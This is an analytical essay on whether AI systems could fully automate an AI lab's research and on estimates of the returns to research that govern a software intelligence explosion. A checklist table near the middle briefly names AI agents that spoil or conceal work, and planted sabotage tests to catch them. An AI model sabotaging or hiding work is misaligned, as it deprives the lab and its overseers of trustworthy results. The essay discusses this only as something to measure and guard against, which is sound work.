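Bloomberg reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had shown its staff a scale with five levels of AI: chatbots, reasoners, agents, innovators and organizations. The scale distinguishes innovators, which can help with invention, from AI at the top level, which can do the work of an organization. But organizations range from corner shops to OpenAI, so the top level would need a much fuller description before anyone could test for it.

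*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of automation, from using AI to suggest hypotheses to having teams of artificial researchers carry out "all parts of the pipeline". The pipeline has four stages: choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. These stages cover more than any single job, but less than Epoch AI's list of the work that labs do. There is no separate stage for dividing computing power among teams, combining their changes in one training run, or serving the finished model. AI could therefore complete all four stages of every experiment while the lab still relied on people to produce a model from the results.

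### The step from a researcher to a lab

Kokotajlo and Lifland take this step in very few words. Once superhuman AI researchers exist, they write, "all the labor is automated". Written out in full, the argument is roughly this:

1. An AI system can do everything that the best human researcher does at work.
2. The lab can afford to run many copies of it.
3. Whatever else the lab needs is also intellectual work, which the copies can do or learn to do.
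4. So the copies can run the lab's research without human staff.

There is a good case for the third premise. People write evaluations, repair training code and decide which team gets the GPUs by thinking, talking and using computers, and many of these people began as researchers. A system general enough to match the best researcher would probably learn these tasks too, and it could train a specialised model for anything it did badly. It could also learn quickly. xAI took about two years to build a competitive lab, and an AI system working 30 times as fast as a person could do two years' worth of thinking in 24 days, although its chips and training runs would not speed up to match.

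Even a person with the best researcher's abilities cannot run a lab on their first day, because they also need things other than ability.

Access is the simplest example, since a system cannot repair a training run without permission to change the code. Labs may also restrict access when their systems become more capable, as OpenAI did in the summer of 2026 with its container service and Astra.

The copies also need the lab's accumulated records. Without them, even a brilliant newcomer may repeat old failures. Copies working inside an existing lab can read what the staff wrote down and ask them about the rest. If the staff have left, or the same model is running at another company, the copies have to rediscover whatever they can't look up. For lessons from large training runs, this could take months of computing. Automating an existing lab is therefore easier than using the same AI system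 to start one.

Somebody must also have authority over the computing power. Tworek and Pachocki were both excellent researchers, but their dispute at OpenAI was still about who had the final say. A million equally good AI researchers would have the same problem, unless they all agreed because they shared blind spots. The lab could put one copy in charge, but the company also needs computing power for its customers, and its owners may not want an AI system to decide how much revenue to give up for research.

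Even with all this, the copies have to divide the work and combine the results, and groups of agents still often fail at that when the parts depend on one another. The lab also has a few physical needs, such as replacing failed chips in the data center. If technicians doing this work were the only people still needed, the lab would not be fully automated in the strict sense, but relying on them would hardly slow its research.

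These gaps could all close quickly. A lab can give agents access in an afternoon, and the agents can help organize its records. Coordination might take longer, since nobody yet knows how to organize a very large group of agents for research. The delay between a superhuman researcher and an automated lab could therefore be short, particularly if the lab has prepared, but forecasts should still account for it with an estimate.

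### How AI 2027 turns milestones into speed-ups

Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimate how long people working without AI would take to get from each milestone to the next, using the same hardware throughout. They then estimate how much faster research would go with the AI available at each milestone. The table gives their median estimates. The gap between a superintelligent AI researcher and the best human researcher is twice the gap between that person and the company's median researcher. Artificial superintelligence is much better than the best person at every cognitive task.

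| Milestone | Speed of software research, relative to people alone | Time for people alone to reach the next milestone | Forecast time with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 times | 4 years | about 4 months |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 times | 19 years | about 4 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 times | 95 years | about 2 months |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 times | | |

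Four years of research would take almost ten months at five times human speed and about two months at 25 times. The simulation raises the speed gradually from the first to the second, so the research takes about four months. It also allows a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher. These estimates are very uncertain, and the 80% interval for the time from superhuman to superintelligent researcher runs from about two weeks to 56 years.

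The estimate for the superhuman coder partly accounts for how a lab works. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that coding becomes about 100 times as fast, but they expect research as a whole to speed up only fivefold, because the lab still has to wait for experiments and interpret the results. Part of the gain comes from reorganization. A lab now divides its GPUs among many teams partly because any one team would leave them idle while it wrote code. If coding took almost no time, the lab could give all its GPUs to its most important project for a while. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that this would make research 1.5 to 3 times as fast, but the lab would have to agree on which project was most important.

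The estimate for the superhuman researcher starts from the assumption that every employee works 30 times as fast with the same computing power, which would speed up research by an estimated factor of seven. Having 30 times as many workers multiplies this by only three, and making everyone as good as the best researcher multiplies it by another 2.5. The estimate then falls by between 5% and more than 70%, because copies of one model lack the diversity of a human staff, which leaves a speed-up of about 26 times.

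The forecast accounts for organization mainly by discounting the output of a labour force, rather than simply multiplying one researcher's output by the number of copies. There is little evidence for the size of these discounts. The discount for scarce computing power is an adjusted figure from a poll of six AI safety researchers. The estimated value of having only top researchers comes from asking eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. No factor covers building evaluations, merging changes or giving agents access, and any slowdown from coordinating 30 times as many workers is included only implicitly, in the guess that they would triple progress.

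Kokotajlo and Lifland also listed the gains from a superhuman researcher and multiplied them, much as they had for the coder. They got 417, which they set aside because it felt too high. They list this as a limitation of their estimate for the coder. It is a serious one, because if a method gives an implausible answer for one milestone, a plausible answer for another may be luck.

A better reply to the objection that the slowest step limits the pace of research is that AI could choose more informative experiments. If each experiment takes as long as before but is twice as informative, research goes twice as fast even though no step is quicker. This could greatly weaken a bottleneck in computing power, provided the AI can tell good experiments from bad ones in advance. It would not help much if the lab was waiting for a decision or for repairs to a faulty cluster.

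The group's later work has added some of what was missing. The August 2026 version of the model includes the training that a lab must do before a software improvement yields a better system, which makes a very fast acceleration less likely. Brendan Halstead adjusted his own forecast further because real AI research has "many more steps and interacting stages" than the model. In a quarter of his simulations, he set a minimum of six months between the automated coder and AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Without this adjustment, his forecast would have assumed that the extra stages cause no delay, but the adjustment is a guess because nobody has measured the delays.

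### Acceleration without full automation

Progress can speed up a lot while a lab still needs people. Anthropic came close to overlooking this in its February 2026 risk report, which argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low because the model was not close to fully automating the necessary work. The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees on whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Anthropic was using a test of whether the model could replace a researcher to rule out a danger that might not require replacing anyone.

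METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) objects that AI could dramatically accelerate progress without full automation. For example, AI systems might do all the engineering, run the experiments and analyse the results while people chose the overall direction. The superhuman coder in *AI 2027* is a similar case, since research goes five times as fast while people still choose the experiments.

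The survey was weak evidence even about the entry-level job. The lowest probability employees could choose was "less than 50%", which covers both 1% and 49%. Five of the 16 gave a less reassuring answer at first. Anthropic then contacted them to clarify what they had meant, and one never directly answered the question. METR said that on the report's evidence alone it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of its own tests of the model and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research.

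By August, Anthropic was reporting that AI had made its research significantly faster but had probably not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR's estimate of a doubling followed in the autumn. People were still supervising all the work in Anthropic's index of research automation, so AI seems to have substantially accelerated research well before it could run the lab.

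### A checklist for a lab without staff

To establish that AI had automated a whole lab, an observer would have to check each function the lab needs. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 measurements of research automation and its effects, several of which could help.

| The lab needs | Without staff, AI systems would have to | Relevant measurements proposed so far |
|---|---|---|
| A research direction | choose projects, divide the computing power and drop what fails | surveys of AI's part in high-stakes decisions |
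| Experiments | design, run and interpret them, even where nothing gives a score | tests on research tasks; comparisons of AI-only, human-only and mixed teams |
| Evaluations | notice when a test has become misleading and write a better one | the share of AI-produced work that later proves defective |
| A main training run | combine many teams' changes and diagnose unfamiliar faults | records of how researchers spend their time; lists of what AI may do without approval |
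| Know-how | keep using lessons after the people who learned them have left | none |
| Protection against sabotage | catch agents that spoil or conceal work | planted sabotage attempts; counts of real incidents |
| Hardware and supplies | get failed machines replaced and obtain chips, power and data | none |

The other proposals include staff surveys, the number of researchers, the division of computing power among activities, and computing's share of research spending. Companies could report the last three fairly easily. But a lab might employ fewer researchers because it was short of money, or spend a larger share on computing because chips had become more expensive. Chan, Padarath and colleagues therefore recommend reading the measurements together. For instance, if AI takes part in more high-stakes decisions while the defects in its work increase, that is more worrying than either trend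 alone. They suggest companies could report sensitive figures confidentially to governments.

The comparison of AI-only, human-only and mixed teams comes closest to testing whether people are still necessary. If mixed teams do no better than AI systems alone, people no longer add much to that kind of task. But a team working on a benchmark does not have to maintain the lab around it, and people may have prepared the data, tests and computing that the team uses.

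A lab could get more direct evidence by giving agents one complete project, such as taking the deduplication filter from an idea to a change in the main training recipe. The agents would have the same records and computing power as a human team, and people would step in only when the agents asked or when safety required it. Staff would log every request and note whether the agents needed only permission or did not know what to do. Many requests for permission would mean the lab was keeping people in the process by choice. Requests for help would identify work that people still had to do, including work nobody had thought to put on a checklist.

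## Counting researchers or measuring organizational capability in estimates of returns to research

If a lab automated all its research, the returns to research effort, or r, would largely determine whether its progress then sped up or faded. Forecasters have mostly estimated r by counting people, papers or chips, which leaves out whatever makes a well-organized lab more productive than a badly organized one with the same staff and hardware.

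### Deriving r

The usual starting point is an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain productivity growth in a whole economy. For AI, let A be software efficiency, which doubles when a lab needs half as much computing to reach the same performance. Let I be the research input, such as the number of researchers. Then

growth rate of A = θ · I^λ · A^(−β)

where θ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

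The exponent λ describes how much progress speeds up when more researchers work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, a lab needs four times as many researchers to go twice as fast, because some of them duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same researchers make progress about 29% more slowly each time efficiency doubles.

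For A to keep growing at a steady rate, I^λ has to rise as fast as A^β. Each doubling of the input then supports r = λ/β doublings of efficiency. If a lab's research input doubles every year and its software efficiency doubles 1.4 times a year, r is 1.4. When research input grows at a steady percentage rate, its cumulative total doubles as often as its current level, so either gives the same r.

Now suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If software becomes twice as efficient to run, the lab can run twice as many AI researchers, so I is proportional to A. Substituting this into the equation gives

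growth rate of A = constant · A^(λ − β)

If r is above 1, λ is larger than β and the growth rate rises as A rises. With r at 1.4, an extra doubling of the workforce eventually leads to 1.4 doublings of efficiency. These give the lab 1.4 more doublings of its workforce, which lead to almost two doublings of efficiency, and so on. With r at 0.7, the successive gains are 0.7, 0.49 and 0.34 doublings of efficiency, and progress fades. If r is 1, progress continues at a constant rate.

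Research could speed up greatly when the lab first automates it, even if r is below 1. With λ at 0.5 and no shortage of computing power, a workforce a thousand times as large would immediately make progress about 32 times as fast. Whether the pace then rises or falls depends on r.

The derivation is simplest when A measures how efficiently a model runs. If A measures how efficiently a lab can train a model, the lab may use an improvement to train a more capable system rather than to run more copies. Chan and colleagues then have to assume that the effective number of researchers grows in proportion to training efficiency, an assumption they call potentially questionable. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, points out that when A is efficiency, the equation describes an explosion of labour rather than intelligence. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he regards it as something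 of a lower bound, because AI systems could also use their research time to make themselves more intelligent.

### Estimates from papers, staff and chips

The most recent estimates come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a 2025 Epoch AI newsletter article by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill on computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Ho and Whitfill took the growth of software efficiency in each field from earlier research and measured research input from a database of publications. They describe this input as the number of papers, while Chan and colleagues describe it as the number of different authors.

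Their central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with the highest for language models, but the uncertainty is very large. The 90% interval for language models runs from about 1.1 to 3.2, entirely above 1, but the intervals for the other two fields run from 0.7 to 2.1 and from 0.4 to 2.7. Taken at face value, these figures suggest that acceleration after full automation is quite likely but far from established.

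Ho and Whitfill criticise their own data. A count of papers on language misses work in neighbouring fields, such as the computer vision research that inspired a standard component of today's language models. But counting all computer vision papers too would include many that had nothing to do with language. Their measure of output is also weak, because they had only an average growth rate for each field and had to assume that progress was steady. With so little data, the result depends heavily on the assumptions they started with.

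They also tried a measure based on OpenAI alone. By their figures, since late 2022 the company's computing power had grown about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency across language models had roughly tripled each year. They gave computing power a weight of two-thirds, roughly its share of OpenAI's research spending. Research input then grew about 3.2-fold a year, slightly faster than efficiency, which makes r about 0.96. If staff were the only input, r would be about 1.3. Leaving out computing power therefore moves r from just below the threshold to well above it.

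This measure excludes research outside OpenAI, which the company could read and use. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including it would lower the growth of the input and raise r.

Acceleration is harder if computing power stays fixed. If computing has a weight of two-thirds in research input and only the number of researchers grows, each doubling of the workforce raises total input by a third of a doubling. Ho and Whitfill note that this would cut all their central estimates to below 1. The size of the cut depends on how easily researchers can make up for scarce computing power, which nobody has measured well.

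*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), an earlier survey of methods, shows how hard it is to choose the right input. It applies several statistical techniques to economic productivity, computer chess and other kinds of software. One example is Stockfish, a free chess program whose efficiency was tracked from 2013 to 2024. The input could be the few people working on leading chess programs or everyone in the world who studies game-playing software. In a new field the smaller group often grows much faster, because it starts from almost nothing, so an analyst who counts only that group gets a lower r. Stockfish's efficiency also jumped in 2020, when its developers added a neural network, so even a good measure of input may not explain progress from year to year.

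Erdil and colleagues report that comparing how well different measures of research input explain past progress often fails to identify the best one. In many cases, no measure fits the data significantly better than the assumption that research effort makes no difference. Research effort obviously does make a difference, so the data must be too sparse or too noisy to reveal it. Whitfill and Wu read this survey as imperfect and mixed evidence that returns could be high enough for an explosion.

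Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson are more confident that acceleration could happen. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a nonprofit that studies the effects of advanced AI, they argue that software progress could plausibly bring faster and faster improvement even if hardware stayed constant. They add that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient in the past, so delays from experiments and training could shrink as progress continues.

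A simulation in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses two research inputs: the thinking that goes into better algorithms and the computing power for testing them. It holds computing power constant and makes the amount of thinking proportional to the level of software. It also assumes that half of recent AI progress came from better software and half from more computing power. It has no separate input for how well the lab is organized, so the estimated return to the other inputs includes any effect that organization had on past progress.

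### Researchers working in parallel

Chan and colleagues use Ho and Whitfill's estimates to calculate how fast progress could accelerate. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so r is about 1.4. They assume software efficiency at first doubles every 4.5 months. Each doubling would then take about 76% as long as the one before, and after roughly 17 months progress would be ten times as fast as at the start.

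But a λ of 1.40 is hard to believe, because it means that doubling the number of researchers would multiply the pace by about 2.6, as if researchers never got in one another's way. Ho and Whitfill call a value above 1 unrealistic. They say the data are too limited to estimate λ and β separately, and hope that their ratio is more reliable. Erdil and colleagues cite a review of many earlier studies that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding researchers, which means a λ well below 1.

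The speed of the acceleration depends on the sizes of λ and β as well as their ratio. If λ and β were both half as large, r would still be about 1.4, but each doubling would take 87% as long as the last, and a tenfold acceleration would take about 32 months instead of 17. A forecast can therefore correctly predict that progress will accelerate but misjudge the timing by more than a year.

Even a sensible λ may not hold for an enormous workforce. Economists developed the equation for inputs that grow by a few percent a year, and it has no upper limit on how much researchers can do at once, so it predicts that enough of them could make any amount of progress in five minutes. Ho and Whitfill object that this is impossible even with infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, who led OpenAI's early work on language models, because somebody still has to run experiments and wait for the results. The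 economist Philip Trammell has proposed a different equation, in which the existing level of software limits how much extra researchers can achieve. His equation is more realistic but harder to fit to the available data.

Ord reaches a similar conclusion by considering how long each round of improvement takes, from one AI system to the better one it helps build. In the standard equation, an r above 1 makes A infinite by some definite date. Nobody takes this literally, but it implies that the rounds keep getting shorter without limit. If every round took at least a month, a lab could complete at most twelve in a year, and its progress that year would be finite however large each improvement was. Ord shows that growth could still outpace every exponential without ever becoming infinite.

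### What a headcount leaves out

Organizational capability could change the forecast. Suppose a lab's software efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of its staff. An analyst who uses headcount would estimate that r is 1.4 and predict acceleration after full automation.

But as the lab hired, it also built better shared code and evaluations and learned to combine its teams' results. Suppose these improvements raised each researcher's effective contribution by half a doubling, or about 41%, every time the staff doubled. Research input is then the number of staff multiplied by organizational capability, and it rose by 1.5 doublings for each doubling of staff. The return on this input is 1.4 divided by 1.5, or about 0.93.

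If automation multiplies the workers but leaves the rest of the organization unchanged, each doubling of efficiency adds only one doubling of research input. The return on that input is 0.93, which is below 1, so progress slowly fades. But if organizational capability keeps growing with the workforce as it did before, each doubling of workers adds 1.5 doublings of input. The return is then 1.5 times 0.93, or 1.4, and the analyst's forecast is correct.

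The error can also go the other way. Suppose the lab hired so quickly that the quality of its staff fell, and each doubling of headcount added only 0.8 doublings of research input. The lab got the same 1.4 doublings of efficiency from less input, so the return is 1.4 divided by 0.8, or 1.75. If automation adds workers without lowering their average quality, as copying an AI system does, the loop has a return of 1.75, and the analyst has underestimated the acceleration.

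The table shows how long ten further doublings of software efficiency, roughly a thousandfold improvement, would take in each case if the first doubling takes 4.5 months and β is 0.5.

| Case | Return in the loop | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Capability grew in the past, but only workers multiply now | 0.93 | 50 months |
| Progress at a constant rate | 1.00 | 45 months |
| Capability and workers both grow as before | 1.40 | 26 months |
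| Staff quality fell in the past, but stays constant now | 1.75 | 18 months |

In the first case, the return is slightly below 1 and progress slows, but the lab still gets its thousandfold improvement only five months later than it would at a constant rate. The return would reach the threshold of 1 if organizational capability grew by just 0.07 doublings for each doubling of workers, a seventh of its earlier rate.

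There is some reason to think both effects have been at work in real labs. Cunningham (discussed below) cites estimates that frontier labs' staff has been growing two- to threefold a year. At that rate, even if nobody left, between half and two-thirds of the staff would have joined within the past year. Newcomers take time to become useful, and their experience elsewhere may not fully transfer. Heart surgeons, for example, seemed to gain little at one hospital from recent practice at another. Erdil and colleagues also cite the economists Ekerdt and Wu, who argue that an additional researcher may be less productive than the average one. Dividing research spending by wages, a common way of estimating research input, may not fully correct for this difference.

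But the newcomers joined labs with much better tools than their predecessors had. An engineer who starts a training run today has software that restarts it after a hardware failure, and can compare the result with thousands of earlier experiments. Researchers across the field also share far better free software than they did ten years ago, an improvement that counts of papers don't measure. Nobody knows whether such gains have outweighed the loss from hiring so many inexperienced people.

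The direction of the bias therefore depends on which effect was larger. Its importance for a forecast depends on whether a lab can copy and improve its organization the way it copies and improves its software. Some parts of the organization are easy to copy. A million agents can use the same training code, and a lab can reuse a division of labour that has worked before. Copying keeps each worker as productive as before, but the more optimistic forecast also requires organizational capability to grow. The AI researchers would have to keep improving the tools, the evaluations and the division of labour as their numbers increase.

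They may well be able to do this for anything they can test quickly. But some of a lab's know-how, such as which small-scale results to trust and which combinations of changes cause trouble, comes from its largest training runs. If a lab with fixed hardware uses its efficiency gains to train more capable models, it can't also double the number of those runs every time it doubles its AI workforce.

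### Four frictions and the missing evidence

Chan and colleagues discuss four frictions that could prevent an intelligence explosion, and are open about how little direct evidence there is on each.

| Friction | Their reading of the evidence | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | probably not enough to prevent an explosion | the true research input, and how to measure software quality |
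| Limited computing and data | mixed for computing; varies by field for data | whether experiments must grow with the largest models, and where AI can learn from quick, reliable feedback |
| Tasks that are hard to automate | need not prevent an explosion if automation is fast enough | which tasks will stay hard, and how much they will hold up the rest |
| Processes that take time | no direct evidence | how far labs can improve models without long new training runs |

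The return to research, r, appears only in the first row, where an r above 1 is the main reason for optimism about acceleration. The calculation that gives a tenfold speed-up in 17 months leaves out the other three frictions. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this and present the result as what would happen if r stayed at its estimated level and no other bottleneck emerged.

They also explain why r may be wrong. Past estimates come from years in which computing power grew very quickly, and some software improvements, such as the transformer (the design behind today's language models), help much more at large scale than at small scale. If part of the apparent return to research was really a return to bigger computers, r would be lower once computing power stopped growing.

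Other omissions could make the true r higher. Most estimates cover only pre-training, although labs have also made great progress in post-training and in the software that lets models use tools. More capable AI researchers might also be worth more than the equation implies, since perhaps no number of mediocre researchers can replace one genius. Counting workers would miss this effect, which would strengthen the loop.

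Organizational capability is not listed separately here, though it affects every item in the list. A well-organized workforce duplicates less work, wastes fewer experiments and notices sooner which task is holding it up. Since Chan and colleagues count better research management as a software advance, AI systems that improve a lab's organization would be part of the loop. The historical data can't show how much of past progress came from such improvements, and therefore how much would be lost if they stopped.

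They conclude that a software-driven explosion is consistent with the evidence so far, and that the stakes justify preparing for one. This seems right, but the evidence is so thin that it is also consistent with progress that speeds up for a while and then levels off.

### Whether the loop is strong enough now

The estimates of r describe a lab after full automation. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask whether today's feedback loop, which still includes people, could already support a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning one that AI systems can keep going without any growth in staff, training hardware or other outside inputs. By their rough calculation, the loop is "not currently strong enough", though it appears to be getting stronger.

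They divide the loop into three links:

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

One estimate of the return to research divides the growth of software efficiency by the growth of research inputs. In its data, efficiency and inputs both roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. Capability is measured on Epoch AI's index, where each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

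For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must at least double the lab's research effort, which means each point must raise it by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching to the newer model made its research at least 15% more productive.

Nobody has directly measured how much productivity rises with each point a model gains, so Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 16 points lower. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet alongside its first coding agent in February 2025, when it was not clear that AI made engineers any faster. Since then, Anthropic's staff have reported being four times as productive with AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, so doubling research effort would raise productivity by just over half a doubling.

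The fourfold figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say, and making people faster raises research effort by a smaller factor, because research also needs computing power. Both problems suggest that the loop was weaker than 9% implies. However, an average over 16 points would not show a recent change, and the latest models probably add much more per point than the first ones did. To meet the condition over the whole period, staff would have had to become around ten times as productive. Anthropic's employees reported a twelvefold gain in October, but with a later and more capable model.

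The result also depends on the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues also list Ho's estimate that software efficiency across all of model development grows tenfold a year. With that figure and the same growth in inputs, the return would be about 2.1 and the loop would be just strong enough, even at 9% a point. With an estimate of 2.5-fold growth for large-scale pre-training, the loop would return less than half a doubling. We can't yet tell from the data which side of the threshold the labs were on.

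Their measure of research effort, like a headcount, leaves out organizational capability. They add up the growth in staff, in computing for experiments and in computing for AI researchers, each weighted by its share of spending. This includes what a lab pays the engineers who improve its code, but not how much more useful the code has become. If organizational capability had added half a doubling of research input for every doubling they measured, the return would be 0.67 instead of 1. Each point of capability would then have to raise research effort by about 23%.

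The calculation also relies on steady growth, but labs' use of AI researchers has not grown steadily. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If that share was tiny at the start, total research input may not have grown much faster than usual. But Cunningham and colleagues had no data on how much labs spend on computing for AI researchers, so they left growth in that spending out of their main estimate.

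Even if the loop becomes strong enough, it may not stay that way. Agents may be much better at improving some parts of the software than others. For example, if the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip already reaches half its maximum possible speed, agents can at most double it. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress accelerates until the easy improvements run out. They also think acceleration is initially more likely on tasks that are easy to check, such as improving AI algorithms, than in the messier work that makes up much of the economy.

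Two members of the team, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, summarized an early version of the result in a July note for METR (2026), where they described the numbers as very loose and a first draft. They considered the reasons an acceleration might not last, found none overwhelming, and concluded that they could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

### Data that would separate capability from headcount

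Cunningham and colleagues' simplest request is that labs publish how many people they employ by role and seniority. Outsiders could then see whether fast hiring had reduced the share of experienced researchers, and could treat researchers and engineers as different inputs. Even a rough breakdown would improve on the headcounts that Whitfill and Wu had to use, which combined research staff with operations and product staff.

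Cunningham and colleagues also want labs to report their total research spending and an index of what research inputs cost. Without the index, it would be unclear whether a lab that doubled its spending was doing twice as much research or paying higher salaries. They suggest asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The answers would be opinions, but managers know their own bottlenecks better than outsiders do. Better records of how much computing went into each model since 2024 would improve estimates of software efficiency, the other component of r.

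None of these figures would measure organizational capability. To measure it, a lab would need to keep its workers the same while the organization around them changed, which it can do with AI agents. Each year it could save a copy of its code, experiment records, evaluations and agent instructions. It could then give the same version of an AI model the same research problems and computing power, once with last year's copy and once with this year's.

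If 100 agents in this year's environment achieve as much as 141 in last year's, organizational capability has risen by half a doubling. If the lab's staff doubled over the same year, this matches the first version of the example, and measuring by headcount would overstate the return to research. The lab could also run 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents in one unchanged environment to see how quickly the benefit of extra workers falls. If it then let the agents improve the environment between rounds, it could measure whether capability grows along with the workforce.

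The problems would have to include some without a ready-made score, since a test of only quick, checkable tasks would favour the parts of the organization that are easiest to copy. Saved files would also miss habits that exist only among the staff, such as whom an engineer consults before a large run. To estimate how much these habits contribute, the lab could let some groups of agents ask its staff questions and compare them with groups that have only the files.
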